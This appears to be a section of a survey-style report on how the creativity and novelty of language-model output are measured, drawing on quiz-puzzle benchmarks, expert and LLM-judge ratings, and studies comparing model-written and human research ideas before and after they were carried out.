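- An insight is new and also true or useful. A proposal to write a licence application in verse may be unique, but it is not an insight.
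- Inspiration is an effect on a reader. A familiar or even mistaken proposal can still lead someone to a better one.

"New" also has two meanings. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. For example, a company that has never applied for a licence may benefit greatly from advice that every experienced applicant knows, but an inventor who wants a patent needs an idea that is new in history. Evaluators should decide which kind of novelty matters before they ask anyone to rate it.

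### Creative questions with one answer

A question can require creativity and still have a reference answer. For example, the answer to the riddle "What type of cheese is made backwards?" is Edam, which is "made" spelled backwards.

In *CRESOWLVE*, Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) consider such riddles artificial. They built a benchmark of 2,061 puzzles from "What? Where? When?", a Russian television quiz in which teams of six have 60 seconds to connect facts from different subjects and agree on a short answer. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 76% of the English versions according to an LLM judge that had the reference answers, but only 51% by exact match.

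The researchers also tested the models on 352 questions from the same quiz that required only factual knowledge. On the English versions, every model scored 6 to 17 percentage points lower on the creative questions. The number of facts a puzzle required did not predict how hard it was. One of the most common mistakes was to recall the right facts but miss the connection between them.

Ismayilzada and colleagues say they measure "process creativity, not output creativity". The quiz's editors already knew every answer, so a correct answer can be new to the solver but not new in history. It may not be new to the model either, because the puzzles are public, and the researchers found signs that Gemini had memorized some of the Russian ones. Matching a reference answer is a valid way to score these puzzles, but it can't show whether a model has ideas that nobody has written down.

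### Novel compared with what?

A rater can judge whether an answer is coherent by reading it, and how varied a model's answers are by comparing them with one another. Hou and colleagues point out that judging novelty requires a comparison with something outside the model's answers. A rater can refute a claim of novelty by finding one precedent, but failing to find one does not prove the claim, because a precedent may be unpublished, in another language or worded differently.

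A search that finds no precedent for an idea is some evidence that the idea is new. Suppose that 40 of 100 ideas have a precedent, and a search finds precedents for 20 of them. Of the remaining 80 ideas, 60 are new, so each has a 75% chance of being new, up from 60% before the search.

Automatic measures of novelty compare an answer only with material that a program can process. The benchmark by Hou and colleagues compares some texts with existing human writing, computer programs with known human solutions, and uses for an object with its common uses. Across 17 models, scores on these measures were often only weakly correlated. The score for novel programs had a negative correlation (−0.25) with a score for surprise in short stories.

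The measure for programs also rewards failure, because it counts the techniques in a model's program that no human solution used. A nonsensical program could therefore get a perfect score. The benchmark's measure for mathematics gives credit for novelty only after a judge has found the solution correct, so it is closer to a measure of insight.

Other evaluators use no outside comparison. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to rate a story's originality from 0 to 5, according to how well the story avoids clichés and predictable plots. This may reasonably measure how familiar a story feels, but the judge could give full marks to a retelling of an obscure novel. For questions with correct answers, the same study defines originality as the number of different correct answers a model gives, which measures diversity.

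### Expert judgement

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which measures creativity without defining it in advance. People who know a field independently rate a set of works, such as poems, using their own sense of what "creative" means. Each rater sees the works in a different random order and compares them with one another rather than with an absolute standard. If the ratings agree well, each work's score is its average rating.

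Amabile defines a work as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is, so the experts' agreement is part of the definition as well as a check on reliability. This definition works better for judging poems than for judging claims of historical novelty, because experts who don't know of a precedent can all wrongly agree that an idea is original.

Sometimes raters don't agree well enough about originality for it to be scored. Hou and colleagues used questions from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, such as what would happen if people lost the ability to sleep. Three researchers rated each answer in a sample. Kappa for originality was below 0.4, so Hou and colleagues left it out of the scores for this task. They kept three other qualities whose kappas were only slightly higher, between 0.42 and 0.45. Raters agreed more about the originality of uses for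 everyday objects, such as a bottle, with a kappa of 0.65.

The same benchmark compares an LLM judge with experts on creative writing. The experts had rated 36 stories by language models for an earlier study. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for originality of theme and content, but only about 0.4 for originality of thought and of form. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed a test of whether it could replace one of the experts. The test leaves out each expert in turn and measures whether the judge agrees with the remaining experts about as well as the omitted expert did.

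The test includes an allowance, so a judge can pass even if it does somewhat worse than the expert it replaces. Hou and colleagues also dropped the criteria on which the experts disagreed too much or the judge failed, so the judge's success on the rest doesn't show that it can rate originality in general.

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, report better agreement between an LLM judge and people. The judge ranked 30 solutions to practical problems by novelty, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with people's. The sample is small, and the task was easier because the judge only had to compare the solutions with one another, not determine whether any of them already existed.

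### Rating research ideas

Research ideas allow a harder test, because other people can search for precedents and carry the ideas out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 language-technology researchers each write one idea for a new way to prompt language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It expanded the distinct ideas into full proposals and ranked the proposals in a tournament.

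The study used 49 of the system's top-ranked proposals, and another 49 that Si selected by hand from its output. (The two sets had 17 in common.) A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from. These are the average ratings from 1 to 10:

| Quality | People's ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, selected by Si |
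|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues analyzed the results by review, by idea or by reviewer. The small differences in feasibility could be due to chance. The human writers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers placed their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

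Reviewers often disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's ratings to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. Agreement was 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The same calculation gave 71.9% for finished papers submitted to a large conference. The best LLM judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. With this much disagreement, the ratings can still be used to detect an average difference between two groups of ideas, but they are unreliable for picking the single best idea.

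### Copying that reviewers missed

Of the 298 reviews, 80 linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not novel, but some precedents are easy to miss. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had 13 experts examine 50 model-written research documents and told them to assume that the models had copied. The documents were 36 new proposals from the same system, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

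The experts concluded that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) copied earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. The original authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all 50 documents), and Gupta and Pruthi could not reach them for the rest. Two of Si and colleagues' four examples were among the confirmed cases. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

One of those examples was a proposed method for measuring a language model's uncertainty. Each step matched one in a 2023 paper, but the terms were different. For instance, the proposal used "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the original study had not noticed the match.

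In tests by Gupta and Pruthi, software was much better at recognizing a disguised copy of a paper than at finding the original. They used GPT-4o to write disguised versions of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 89% of the copies when given the original, but only 51% when it had to find the original with an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a search system for scientific papers, each found none of the originals in a sample of 36.

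People who expect copying may overestimate it. In four cases, the researchers who did the earlier work thought the experts had overstated the similarity by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts didn't examine any human-written proposals, so the study doesn't show that models copy more often than people do. Nor does it show whether the model reproduced the earlier work or arrived at the same idea independently, though this doesn't matter for uniqueness because the idea wasn't new in either case.

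### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how well the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the people's. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about the results. New reviewers then rated the papers without knowing who had the original idea:

| Quality | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
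|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the people's ideas on all four qualities, and the model's lead disappeared. The people's ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, the final differences between the average ratings per idea could be due to chance.

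The fall in novelty ratings is the strangest result, because carrying out an idea does not make it less new. Papers published in the meantime probably don't explain it, since they should have affected the people's ideas too, and those kept their rating. The ratings may have measured something besides novelty. Perhaps the first reviewers partly rated how impressive the proposals sounded, or the second reviewers gave less credit for novelty when a method did not work.

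The reviewers' comments help explain the other falls. Reviewers often assumed before the experiments that a method would work, but afterwards they could see weak results and missing comparisons. One of the model's ideas had earned praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead, and a reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced a planned human study in this way for six of the model's ideas, but leaving those ideas out did not change the main result.

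The early ratings hardly predicted the later ones. For novelty, the correlation was −0.02 among the model's ideas and −0.08 among the people's. Across all four qualities, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.4. Still, reviewers barely agreed with one another, so their early ratings could not have predicted much.

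Carrying out an idea is also an imperfect test. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that it is expensive and that the result depends partly on the skill of whoever does it. In this study, reviewers rated both groups of projects almost the same for following the original idea and for code quality. Differences in skill therefore probably don't explain why the model's ideas fell further, though they may have affected how well individual projects turned out.

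Both experiments used the same 2024 model, so the results are little evidence of the quality of current models' ideas. The limits of the ratings are less likely to be out of date, because they depend largely on what reviewers can know about an idea before anyone has tried it.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) looked for a cheaper way to test whether ratings predict success. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 research ideas, half of them with access to papers from before June 2023. A program then compared the ideas with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it closely resembled a paper that had many citations or appeared at a leading conference, and it scored zero if it resembled no paper closely enough.

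The ideas written with access to earlier papers scored 0.297 on average, and those written without it scored 0.119. An LLM judge gave the two groups almost the same overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with access to papers, those that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). The correlation for the other ideas was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

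Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But the scoring method could produce the same pattern even if the judge were perfect, because an idea unlike anything in the later papers scores zero however good it is. Jiang acknowledges that the method favors conformity.

The test has two other weaknesses. Ideas written with access to papers matched an average of nine later papers each, so many matches probably reflect a shared topic rather than the same idea. Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months into the period its ideas were supposed to anticipate. One idea was credited for resembling IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023 that may have been in the training data. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that novelty ratings are misleading.

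*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training models to predict which of two research ideas will work better. Evaluators can then score the predictions against experimental results. This would measure how well a model recognizes useful ideas, but not whether the ideas are new.

### Measuring inspiration

In the study by He and colleagues, the measure closest to inspiration is surprise. For stories, this includes how engaging and memorable the text is, but an LLM judge assigns the score, so it is a guess about readers' reactions. For questions with correct answers, surprise is 1 minus the model's average stated confidence in the answers it got right. An underconfident model therefore scores higher, regardless of how readers react.

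In Wang and colleagues' example, the plan for a licence application is meant to give experts ideas, so what matters is what the experts do after reading it. Asking readers whether an answer inspired them is quick, and they know best how they feel, but their feelings may not match what they do next. A reader may admire a proposal and never use it, or reject it and find a better plan while working out what was wrong with it.

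To measure this effect, an evaluator could randomly assign experts to receive one model's answer, another model's answer or no answer. Each expert would then write a plan, and judges would assess the plans without knowing which group each came from. Doshi and Hauser's study of stories, described in "Diversity within and between answers", resembles such a test because it examined what people wrote with a model's help.

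Such experiments need many people. If 10% of experts find a workable plan without help and 20% find one after reading a model's answer, an evaluator would need about 200 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ratings are much easier to collect, but on its own a rating of inspiration measures only how a reader felt. One experiment could show whether ratings are an adequate substitute. If the answers that readers rate as inspiring also lead to better plans, evaluators would have some reason to trust similar ratings later.

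### Proofs, programs and experiments

Some ideas can be tested directly, which makes ratings of their usefulness unnecessary. A valid proof establishes a theorem even if every reviewer expected the approach to fail, and running a new program can show that it is faster than the old one. Si and colleagues note that some systems for mathematics and programming test each idea and use the result to propose the next one, while some in biology and chemistry have their hypotheses tested in a laboratory.

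These tests show whether an idea is true or useful, but not whether it is new, because a correct proof may already have been published. The evidence of novelty is much stronger if specialists have spent decades looking for a proof without finding one, because their work amounts to a far more thorough search for precedents than a reviewer's brief online search.

A company cannot test a proposal for shortening a licence application this way, because it cannot observe how long the same application would have taken without the proposal. Ratings are useful here mainly for filtering out unsuitable proposals. An expert can quickly reject a proposal that relies on a repealed law. If the company needs something new, it can also search for what other companies have already tried and reject those proposals.

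A model can do some of this filtering. Si and colleagues rewrote conference submissions as proposals and showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. It picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, although it may have learned some of the decisions in training. When the researchers used the same method to rank new ideas, the ideas that Si chose by hand got a higher average overall rating than the model's top picks. A filter like this can reduce thousands of proposals to a few worth an expert's time, but it may discard a good idea that looks strange, and it does not establish that the remaining proposals are new or would work.
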